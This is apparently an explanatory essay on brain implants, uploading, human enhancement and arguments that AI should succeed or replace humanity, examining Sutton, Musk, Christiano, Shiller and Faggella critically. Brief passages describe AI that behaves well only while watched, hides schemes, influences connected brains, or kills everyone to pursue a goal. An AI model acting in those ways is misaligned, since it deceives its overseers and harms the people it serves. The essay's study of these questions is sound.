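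In October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits a second for controlling a cursor. The measure combines how quickly and how accurately someone selects targets. Choosing the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so the record equals a little over one such choice a second.

| Link | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8 to 10 on average |
| Neuralink's previous record | 10.39 |
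| Neuralink's record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Paradromics' benchmark, not a patient's performance | More than 200 |
| Musk's most optimistic forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 |

The figure for the mouse comes from Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarizes Neuralink's own publications. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so their rates are hard to compare. The benchmark that the rival company Paradromics reports in its *Clinical Study* measures how much information the implant can carry, not how fast a person can use it to express a thought.

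Much of the recent progress is in convenience. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the system because the signals from their neurons drift. Neuralink cut this to about 10 minutes for some of them by training its software on 50,000 hours of recordings. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), one participant has also used the implant to phone his wife with a synthetic voice and to give commands to the AI agent Grok. The company has not published the accuracy of this prototype.

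These abilities matter a great deal to someone who can't move or speak. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, previously had to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. But an able-bodied person can already phone their family and give instructions to an AI. Musk forecasts a million bits a second, about 88,000 times the current record. However, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits a second whether they are typing, talking or playing video games, although their senses take in vastly more. If thought itself is that slow, a faster connection between brain and computer won't help much.

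Companies that want to sell brain interfaces to healthy people are trying to avoid brain surgery. Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the company hopes to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches many centimeters into tissue, while electrodes reach only a few millimeters. Merge would also add proteins to neurons, probably through gene therapy, to make their activity easier to detect. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

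Other companies are at a similarly early stage. Constantin (2026) reports in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million for an ultrasound system that needs no surgery. Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, whose system would use nanoparticles that people snort, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, a more modest aim than saving humanity from being overtaken.

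### What would the human part contribute?

If the engineering works and Kurzweil's forecast comes true, the machine part of a merged mind would be about a million times as capable as the brain attached to it. Chess gives some idea of what might follow. For several years after computers began beating the world champion, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone. Today a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes its play worse.

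People could still supply the goals, even if the machine did nearly all the thinking. But this works only if the machine reliably does what the person wants, and an AI like that could also take instructions from a keyboard, without a brain connection. If the AI doesn't follow people's wishes, connecting it to someone's brain won't change that, and may give it a way to influence them. Merge Labs' founders say ultrasound could change brain activity as well as read it.

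A faster link could still help people check an AI's work, or understand enough of it to give better instructions. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that humans will need this kind of fusion to keep their grasp on the world. That seems plausible while AI is only somewhat ahead. Later, a merged mind that waited for its human part to approve each decision would fall behind AIs that didn't wait, as companies with close human oversight do in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Merging might therefore give people more time, but they would still have to work out how to make AI share their aims.

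### The first uploads

Uploading might avoid that problem because an upload would start with a human's values. It could also think faster than any biological person, copy itself and improve its own mind. Some people who fear AI therefore hope that uploads could protect humanity from it.

But human values include ambition and cruelty, and every dictator has had a human brain. An upload that ran 1,000 times as fast as a person and made 1,000 copies of itself would also have more power than any dictator, because the copies could do about 19,000 years of work in a week. They would begin with the same loyalties, so they might not check one another as rival officials do. An upload that edited its own mind could also damage its values by accident, with nobody else fast enough to notice.

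Its makers could upload several people who disagreed with one another, limit their speed and monitor them. These are sensible precautions, but they would mean confining and watching people who had done nothing wrong, which is the treatment Bradley and Saad object to.

Opponents of emulation research argued in 2026 that it would do harm long before it produced an upload. To emulate a whole brain, researchers would first have to learn how its parts work, and AI companies could use those discoveries to build more powerful AI even if nobody ever finished the emulation. Researchers might also use machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure, and end up with a model that reasoned well but lacked guilt or affection. Leaving out the slow changes by which brains learn would be safer, but then the upload couldn't form lasting memories and would be little help against AI.

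This argument depends on brains still containing something that AI companies badly need. AI has advanced far while borrowing little from neuroscience, so the harm may be small. Some parts of the research, such as mapping connections, may also reveal little about how brains learn. The bigger weakness in the hope that uploads will protect humanity is that they will probably arrive after human-level AI.

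### Who would get enhanced?

Transhumanists such as Bostrom generally want enhancements to be widely available and individuals to decide which ones to use. Critics expect the rich to get them first and use them to increase their advantage. A treatment that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars would certainly be limited to the rich at first.

How much unequal access matters depends on the enhancement. If your neighbor gets a treatment that prevents dementia, you are no worse off, and you may get it later when the price falls. If your neighbor gets an implant that doubles their output at work, you could lose your job. You might feel forced to get one too, and if everyone did, much of the advantage would disappear. Public funding could help people pay for the implant, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to get one.

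The two arguments for enhancement conflict. Bostrom's conditions require slow changes that people choose freely. If people have to enhance themselves to keep up with AI, the pace of AI will determine how fast they change, and anyone who refuses may lose their income or their say in the future. An enhancement that would be good if adopted over fifty years might be frightening if people had to accept it in five.

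### Is enhancement replacement under another name?

Torres argues that journalists who write only about successionists mislead readers into thinking that others in Silicon Valley want humanity to last. In Torres's view, merging with machines, as Altman hopes to do, or uploading minds, as others hope to do, would also end the species by transforming it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* likewise argues that Altman's "good case" for AI would mean human extinction.

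In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) compares this with the eugenics of the last century. Those eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, whereas transhumanists want a new species to dominate everyone. Torres gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. But he said "I'd rather have my body" than be uploaded as a program that simulates him.

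Transhumanists reply that extinction should not worry us if it is only a change that people choose and live through. Children change as they grow up, but we don't mourn them as if they had died. If all 8 billion people gradually became healthier, wiser and longer-lived, *Homo sapiens* might eventually become something else without the change killing anyone. Torres can still call this extinction, but the word would not imply that anything terrible had happened to anyone.

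The reply works best for the life Bostrom describes, in which one person wakes up each morning with the same memories and a little more ability. Uploading is harder to defend, because nobody knows whether a person would survive it. Torres thinks not, and cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading an expensive form of suicide. If Torres and Pigliucci are right, people who chose to upload would still die.

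The reply also covers only people who agree to change. Some would refuse, and Torres doubts that posthumans would keep them around for long. Children couldn't consent. Bostrom answers Habermas that children don't choose their genes anyway, but that defends creating a different kind of descendant, not a change that someone chooses and lives through.

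## Why do some people accept being replaced?

Enhancement at least promises that people will take part in what comes next. Some writers doubt that most people will, and think people could accept that. Even those who don't believe AI would run the world better may accept being replaced. They may think that nobody can stop it, that AI would be humanity's child, or that a successor is better than nothing if humanity is dying anyway.

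### Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In September 2025 he argued that succession is inevitable, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
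3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but stopping AI would only require a few governments to agree on one thing, not people to agree on how to run the world. According to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates their manufacture. Governments could slow AI down by controlling what those two companies sell, at least until rivals opened factories or AI needed fewer chips. A permanent agreement seems unlikely, but even fifty years would matter a great deal to people alive now.

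The second step is stronger than necessary. Engineers already build AI systems that they can't fully explain, and such systems could overtake people before anyone had a theory of intelligence. This makes Sutton's forecast more plausible but doesn't support his optimism, since he welcomes designed minds partly because we would understand them and could therefore change them.

The third step is plausible, since nothing suggests that human ability is the upper limit. Patel's example is the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo beat the best humans and its successor AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo. Whether researchers will go past the human level everywhere depends on whether anyone stops them, which is the subject of the first step.

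The fourth step fits the history between humans and other apes, but it doesn't fit the history among humans very well. Physicists, for example, take orders from politicians who couldn't understand their papers. Intelligence helps those who want power and are in a position to take it, and an AI might not want it. The step is easier to defend on Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which AI gains power because companies and governments keep giving it more to do.

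Sutton calls the four steps "clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepted them all, but small doubts about each step add up. If each step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%. At 97% each, it is about 89%. Those odds are high enough to justify preparing for succession, but they don't make it inevitable. Treating it as inevitable could also help bring it about, because a government that expects its rivals to build superintelligence whatever happens has a reason to build it first.

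Sutton's conclusion is also very broad. He predicts succession either to AI or to humans augmented by AI, so he would be right whether machines killed everyone or people with brain implants ran a happy world.

### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

Even if succession were certain, people could try to influence when it came, which AI took over and what happened to them afterwards, just as doctors treat cancer even though everyone dies. Patel made this point about Russia before the revolution, arguing that someone who thought the tsar was governing badly should still have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

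Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he sees building one as a triumph of that effort. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed beings. He thinks we should be proud to have started the latest stage. But a stage isn't better just because it comes later, and nobody looks forward to the stars burning out for that reason.

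Sutton also gives more practical reasons. He thinks the world is currently "pretty bad", and that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, so they have less to lose than they imagine. But citizens together have a lot of influence, even if each has very little, and succession would take it away.

Sutton also warns against entitlement, and thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want. But whoever builds a superintelligence makes a choice about the future for everyone, and probably a more lasting one than someone who argues against building it. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, but it is hard to see how it could be on his own premises. If people don't agree about how to run the world, some of them will refuse succession, and if succession is inevitable, it will happen to them anyway.

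### The biological bootloader

Musk has moved from fearing something like Sutton's conclusion to accepting it. In 2014, according to the quotation site Quotewise, he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes an April 2025 post in which he repeated the prediction but not the hope. By October 2026, he was calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for a bootloader.

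Mother Jones took this to mean that humanity would fulfil its cosmic purpose by building AI that "tramples us all". The magazine linked the post to Terafab, a giant chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are building in Texas. Terafab's website refers to becoming "a galactic civilization". Musk's AI company, xAI, did not immediately reply when the magazine asked whether successionism was company policy. Torres reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus read the post as a wish to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball thought Musk was describing a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the post more mildly, as Musk recasting his old warning while still being concerned about AI safety.

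The bootloader metaphor can't settle the dispute. Arena Magazine's *the silicon man* points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up. The bootloader just has nothing more to do, and on that reading humans would survive and watch.

Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a later conversation in which Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that humans couldn't stay in control if there were a million times as much digital intelligence as biological intelligence. "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he said. He suggested that people write more hopeful stories about AI, since it learns from what is online, and imagined AI as a friendly assistant or a gardener. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that on 1 December he said he wanted a future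 in which both humanity and AI develop.

So Musk probably doesn't want humans to die out, and Marcus's reading seems too strong. But Musk now talks about hoping that the loss of human control goes well, rather than about preventing it. That is an odd position for someone who runs an AI company, since he can influence what happens.

### Children of the mind

Moravec made the best-known case for seeing AI as offspring. In *Mind Children*, he argued that culture had been taking over from genes as the main thing humans pass on, and that machines are a product of culture. He thought that once machines could maintain and improve themselves, culture would no longer depend on human bodies. He expected people to live off the machines' work for a while and then fade away like elderly parents. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

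The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky answered the title question of his 1994 essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" with "Yes, but they will be our children." He was thinking largely of people who replace their own worn-out bodies and brains with better ones, which means that many of the "children" would be the original people in rebuilt form. Moravec's argument also covers machines that were never people. Calling both kinds "children" can make being replaced by such machines sound as gentle as living longer.

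Sutton thinks we can choose to call AIs our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough, since the Nazis were human and people would still be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

Moravec's comparison of humanity to elderly parents has a further problem. Parents fade away because they age, but humanity isn't ageing, and could go on having children for as long as it has somewhere to live. The comparison makes the end of all generations seem natural by likening it to the passing of one. Children also don't normally inherit until their parents have died, and in many countries a child who murders a parent loses the inheritance.

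Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't depend on AI being like a child. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over what future beings value. Our biological descendants might also have very different values from ours, just as we have many values that a medieval monk would hate.

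Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values and generations are 25 years apart. After 1,000 years, our descendants would keep 0.95^40, or about 13%, of our values. An AI that shared half our values would be about as far from us in values as humans born 340 years from now.

Anyone who objects to AI only because its values would differ from ours should therefore worry about distant descendants as well. But human values would change slowly enough for each generation to argue with the next, which is what Panickssery wanted when she accepted gradual change. People alive today might also have to live under the AI's values, but none of them will live to see the values of the year 2366.

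### What makes someone an heir?

People usually have several things in mind when they call someone an heir, and AI doesn't have them all to the same degree.

| | Child | Upload | AI trained on human writing | AI trained only on its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Its parents' bodies | One person's brain | Engineers, and millions of writers | Engineers |
| Whether it shares our values | Partly | Almost entirely, at first | It knows them, and may hold some | Only as far as its rewards match them |
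| Who brings it up | A family, over many years | The original's family | A company, through training | Its makers, who set the rewards |
| Who agreed to it | Usually the parents | The person scanned | The company, but few of the writers | The company |

Coming from us can't be enough to make an AI an acceptable successor, since human activity also produced antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Shared values matter more, and an AI trained on human writing has a real claim to them because it has absorbed a vast amount of what people have said about love, fairness and grief. But it could know our values without holding them, as a con artist can with a victim's. Developers train models further to behave well, which may close some of that gap, though a model with other goals might also behave well while people were watching.

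The comparison with children is most useful for thinking about upbringing. Patel said that sensible parents don't plan for a son to become president but do try to raise someone honest who would refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

*On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith's essay about C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, raises a worry about even a good education. Lewis contrasted adult birds, which teach their young to fly, with poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A company that trains AI to please paying customers looks more like a poultry-keeper. If we want to be AI's parents, we may owe it better treatment, as Bradley and Saad argue about emulations.

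Sutton's research makes his talk of offspring harder to accept. He thinks language models, which learn from human writing, are a dead end, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. His example is AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge of the game. If he is right, the AI that succeeds us will have inherited less from us than today's models have. Sutton could answer that infants also learn mainly by trying things, with very little imitation, but infants start with human bodies and needs, which an AI would lack.

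That leaves consent. A few thousand engineers can become parents if they like, but they can't make parents of 8 billion other people.

### A backup for humanity

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) regard human extinction as a tragedy. They propose having AI successors ready to take over only if something like runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic is killing everyone anyway. Alexandre Erler takes the proposal seriously in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) but finds several problems with it.

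Money and effort spent on creating successors might be better spent on keeping people alive, for instance by making AI safer. Erler accepts that preparing only for success would be irresponsible too, so the choice depends on how much each option achieves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a disaster other than AI kills everyone, creating AI successors as a backup has a 20% chance of working, and a world of those successors would be half as good as a human future. The backup is then worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5% of a human future. Spending the same money on prevention would do more good if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

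The insurance also fails against the disaster that many people fear most, a superintelligent AI that kills everyone, because that AI might take the computers the successors need. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the successors might be ready in time and strong enough to resist. Erler answers that friendly AI strong enough to resist could presumably have prevented the extinction. A policy that depended on the hostile AI leaving the successors alone would not be satisfactory.

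Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the hostile AI might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. In the standard scenarios, a powerful AI without consciousness pursues a goal people gave it, but in a way they never intended. For example, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. An AI built purely as a tool probably wouldn't have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

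Erler's most interesting objection concerns successors who feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow for such successors, and even for their continuing particular people's mental lives. If beliefs, desires and memories are defined only by what they do, as functionalists think, then an unconscious machine could have yours. If survival requires only psychological continuity, you might survive as that machine after humanity is gone, without being conscious of anything.

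Erler tests whether this would be worth having by asking whether you would accept extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking. You might play the piano superbly or finish your novel, but you would never notice, and nobody, including you, would ever consciously read the book. Few people would want those years. Erler doubts that a world of unconscious machines would be worth much either, even if they kept making discoveries, because nobody would be there to appreciate the discoveries. In the calculation above, the value of such successors would fall from a half to near zero, so the insurance would be worth almost nothing too.

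Erler concludes that the proposal works much better as an argument for learning how to build conscious AI. If people could survive as conscious machines, he would call the end of the biological species "benign" extinction.

Conscious or not, a backup would also have to keep going without us. If a pandemic killed everyone, successors that relied on human engineers would last only until the power stations failed. Before the disaster, they would already need to be able to run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves. Machines like that could also replace healthy people. It might be better to have them raise new humans from frozen embryos, assuming someone had invented an artificial womb.

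### Which AI would be good enough?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a more general fallback in the 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He calls an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what people want. An unaligned AI has other aims, but some aims might be good enough that we would be glad it had taken over.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9. A good successor therefore has to produce a future at least 90% as good as an aligned AI would, not just one better than extinction.

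He rejects the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. He thinks comparing AI to children is no more accurate than comparing it to corporations. An AI that spread through the galaxy might make its own strange kind of art, or it might do something more like PepsiCo maximizing profit. He also worries that developers could make an AI very good at seeming to deserve sympathy, and that people would then hand the future to whichever AI was most appealing.

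Many people assume that an unaligned AI would have random or alien aims, like the paperclip maker. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that this stereotype is why they expect its future to be worth so little.

Christiano imagines a deliberately impractical plan for finding an unaligned successor that might pass the test. Researchers simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilization. When that civilization is slightly less advanced than ours, they show its members the real world and hand them control. These people would already run on computers, perhaps a thousand times as fast as us. An ecological disaster couldn't easily wipe them out, and they could think as quickly as any AI they built, so they might get through the dangers ahead more safely than we would.

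But they might also be horrible, so Christiano adds a version of the golden rule. The researchers should hand over power only to a civilization that would have done the same for others in our position. That civilization must also be equally selective, because one willing to give power to anyone might pass the world on to somebody worse, and so would be no safer than a random one. If many civilizations followed this rule, more of them would get a future they could be happy with, including some that failed to build aligned AI.

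It would be hard to know who would follow it. The researchers would have to predict how an unfamiliar society would treat another society, and that treatment would depend on how it expected the other society to treat yet another. The simulated people might also realize that someone was watching and pretend to be generous. Rerunning evolution would also put beings who could presumably suffer through famines and plagues. The plan is more useful for describing what we want from a successor, which is roughly that it would have treated us decently if we had been the weaker side.

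An AI like this isn't quite the same as an aligned AI, because it could have a project of its own and still treat people well, as a kind neighbour can. Christiano thought the question of which AIs would be good successors might be the most valuable in moral philosophy, partly because people have to answer it before they build the AI.

Carlsmith first questions how strict the test should be. Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, so a future shaped by almost-human values could be worthless. If a powerful AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Two sets of values can lead to the same choices in everyday life but to completely different choices for someone with unlimited power.

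Carlsmith points out that this applies to people as well. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the universe if they ruled it. Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that everyone would agree after enough reflection. Someone who took the argument to its limit would trust nobody else, and wouldn't trust even their own future self if a book had changed their mind.

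He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks plenty of humans would do far better than a paperclip maker. If he's right, a small difference in values isn't always fatal, and some AIs might be good enough too. If such a difference is always fatal, keeping a human in charge won't save us. Either way, the danger comes largely from giving one agent control of everything. If many agents could check one another, none of them would need perfect values.

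Carlsmith's sympathy for AI also has limits. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among wild bears until one ate him.

Other writers accept a handover with fewer doubts. According to Torres, *AI 2040*, a plan that Scott Alexander helped set out, ends with people willingly giving all power to "virtuous" AIs. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* and thinks that in the best future AI makes most of the important decisions, partly because it could be wiser and kinder than we are. But people would first need strong evidence that the AI had no hidden schemes. It should also have stable preferences, be much more intelligent than humans, be better at philosophy than the best human philosophers, and have done well at something smaller, such as running a company.

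Bentham's Bulldog also wants the AI to keep changing its values in response to good arguments, so that it doesn't make our moral mistakes permanent. This makes the tests less reassuring, because they would measure the AI's values before the handover, and we would be choosing it because those values could change. If Carlsmith is right that different minds may reach different values through reflection, nobody could predict which values this AI would end up with.

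Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which people already let others decide for them. But voters can remove a representative who turns out badly. The handover would eventually give AI control of the legal system, and after that humans could take power back only if the AI agreed.

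## Why do some people think replacement would be better?

Some people would choose replacement even if humanity could easily prevent it. They think that minds better than ours would make a better world, and that we ought to let them replace us.

### An argument for stepping aside

The most careful case for this view appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, a decent species would replace itself with them. The argument goes like this:

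1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural minds in every way that matters morally. They could fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out humanity's worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do it at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, even if this changes who those generations are.
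4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out in comfort, so the cost to people alive now would be low.
6. We should therefore let humanity die out and leave its resources to artificial beings.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and mainly defends the third. He compares it with most people's belief that we shouldn't make ourselves slightly richer if doing so would leave future generations with much worse lives. Suppose we go on burning coal because it is cheap, and people in 2200 suffer as a result. A different energy policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so different people would be alive in 2200. Those who suffer would not have existed under that policy, so if their lives are worth living, burning coal hasn't made them worse off.

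Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think burning the coal would be wrong, which suggests we care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good reason why this concern should rule out making the future worse but never require us to make it better. Almost every large policy also helps some future people and harms others, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

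One of the three objections he considers is that struggle and imperfection give our lives depth. He answers that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, even gambling problems or bad luck in love. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. His answer seems right, given the first two premises.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that designing a good life from scratch is easier than repairing a body that evolution shaped for survival, and that even a perfected human would need food and a lot of space. This is a reason against enhancing bodies, but uploads wouldn't need farmland either. And if a person can survive uploading, people could take part in the better future themselves.

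The last objection is that humans add to the variety of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller expects artificial beings to be more varied than humans, and adds that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. This is a larger concession than it looks, because the species would then survive.

His limits on how replacement could happen have the same effect. He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't think anyone should be barred from having biological children, so extinction would require almost everyone to agree, generation after generation. If 99% of 8 billion people chose artificial children, the 1% who went on having babies would still number 80 million. That is far more than the species needs, and many of their children would probably want babies too.

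### Ten billion humans or 100 billion successors

On the impersonal view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more good, regardless of who enjoys it. In an invented example, the world's resources could support either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 50 each or 100 billion successors with a welfare of 80 each, where zero is a life no better than nothing. The humans' welfare would total 500 billion. The successors' would total 8,000 billion if they were conscious, but zero if they felt nothing.

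If *p* is the chance that they are conscious, replacement has an expected value of 8,000*p* billion, which is more than 500 billion whenever *p* is above 6.25%. Someone who thought it 90% likely that computers can't be conscious would still have to prefer replacement.

But this treats the choice as all or nothing. Suppose the 10 billion humans could live equally well on 1% of the resources and the successors got the other 99%. The expected total would then be 500 + 7,920*p* billion.

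| Chance that successors are conscious | Humans only | Successors only | Both, with humans on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 80 | 579 |
| 6.25% | 500 | 500 | 995 |
| 50% | 500 | 4,000 | 4,460 |
| 100% | 500 | 8,000 | 8,420 |

Keeping both humans and successors is better than replacement, whatever the probability. Removing the humans would free enough resources for at most 80 billion more units of welfare, but would lose 500 billion. So the argument is a reason to create successors but not to get rid of humans. Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion when they divided resources between humans and super-beneficiaries.

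Several assumptions could reverse this, most importantly the share of resources that humans need. If that share is *s*, replacement beats keeping both only when *p* × *s* is above 6.25%. If humans needed 10% of the resources, replacement would be better when *p* was above 62.5%, but if they needed 5%, it would never be better. An estimate of 1% is probably too low while digital minds are new and still competing with people for land and electricity on Earth. That would be a reason to wait until the economy had grown, since little would be lost by waiting if the successors' future could last for millions of years.

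Successors might also use resources far more efficiently. If the same resources could support 10 trillion of them, the humans' 1% would be worth up to 8,000 billion, and replacement would again be better whenever *p* was above 6.25%. If the successors were certainly conscious, replacement would also be better if sharing the world with humans added more than about 5 percentage points to the risk of a war that destroys everybody. But trying to remove humans could easily start that war.

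Some people who hold an impersonal view care about average welfare instead of the total. Successors alone would average 80, while a mixed population would average about 77, so by this standard including humans makes the outcome worse. But the same reasoning would count against having any child likely to be slightly less happy than average, which is hard to accept.

Replacement would also be better if human lives were worth less than nothing. Shiller cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, though most people seem glad to be alive. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Readers who find this absurd may suspect a mistake earlier in the argument. Shiller accepts that sceptics might respond to the whole paper this way, but says they should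 then work out which assumption to reject.

They might reject a single scale of welfare. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, thinks our ethical views will eventually stop applying to beings very unlike us. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself. If he is right, it makes no sense to give such a mind a welfare score of 80 and a human a score of 50. The comparison is more reasonable for successors who love, grieve and plan roughly as we do.

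### Better for whom?

The impersonal view also permits people to take enormous risks with those already alive. Suppose successors have only a 5% chance of being conscious, so their 99% of the resources has an expected value of 396 billion. On this view, we should create them unless the chance that they kill all 10 billion humans is above 79%, the point at which the expected loss starts to exceed the expected gain.

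Many people will see that as a reason to reject the view. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. If we never create the 100 billion successors, none of them is worse off, because they never exist. The 10 billion humans do exist, and some of them would lose something they care about. Replacement would then be worse for some people and better for no one, unless it also helped people who already existed.

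Shiller describes the view that we owe future generations little as extreme and says few people hold it. The coal example shows why, since a strict person-affecting view can't explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who wouldn't otherwise have existed.

Many philosophers hold a view in between. They think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be miserable, but not wrong to leave a happy person uncreated. They can condemn a climate policy that makes future lives wretched, and they can let a policy's good effects make up for its bad ones without thinking we have a duty to create happy people. This answers Shiller's point about policies with mixed effects, but it doesn't explain the case in which the people of 2200 have lives worth living but much worse than the lives other people could have had.

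Someone might argue that if we are going to have descendants anyway, we should prefer the happier ones. Savulescu defends a similar principle, that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, and Shiller extends it to artificial children. But parents who choose one embryo over another still get most of what they want from having a child, whereas giving up biological children altogether could be a great loss to them. Shiller's own principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and someone like Panickssery, who wants her own family to continue, would lose more than that.

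Artificial descendants might reduce that loss. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after we died. This would help people whose projects need someone to carry them on, like the historian who hopes that uploads will read her book. The argument appeals to the interests of people alive now, and it doesn't require anyone to stop having biological children.

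Another response is that human beings have a value that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" because they are sentient, conscious and rational. That would explain why they want successors only as a last resort. But successors with these traits would presumably have the same value, so this is a reason not to sacrifice either group, and gives no reason to rank humans above their successors.

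### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has done the most to promote replacement publicly. He held symposia on the "worthy successor" in San Francisco in June 2025 and in New York that September. According to TechTarget, he has written that such a successor would be more capable and intelligent than all of humanity, better able to survive and, "subsequently", more morally valuable.

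The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three, but it's hard to see why it should. A computer program can play chess far better than any dog, but nobody thinks it matters more than the dog. A bacterium that could survive in space for a million years wouldn't matter more than we do either.

In New York, Faggella put more weight on consciousness. Vox reports that he described it as a flame that humanity carries, and perhaps the rarest thing in the universe. He asked why we wouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. In his view, then, a worthy successor has to be conscious as well as capable. He also wants it to keep gaining new abilities, including ones no human has thought of. He calls the full range of such powers "potentia".

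This is a better standard than capability alone, because it excludes an AI that conquers the galaxy but feels nothing. The astronomer Martin Rees seems to set a similar condition in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. But one torch can light another without going out, so Faggella's image explains why someone might want conscious AI to spread through space, but not why humans on Earth would need to disappear.

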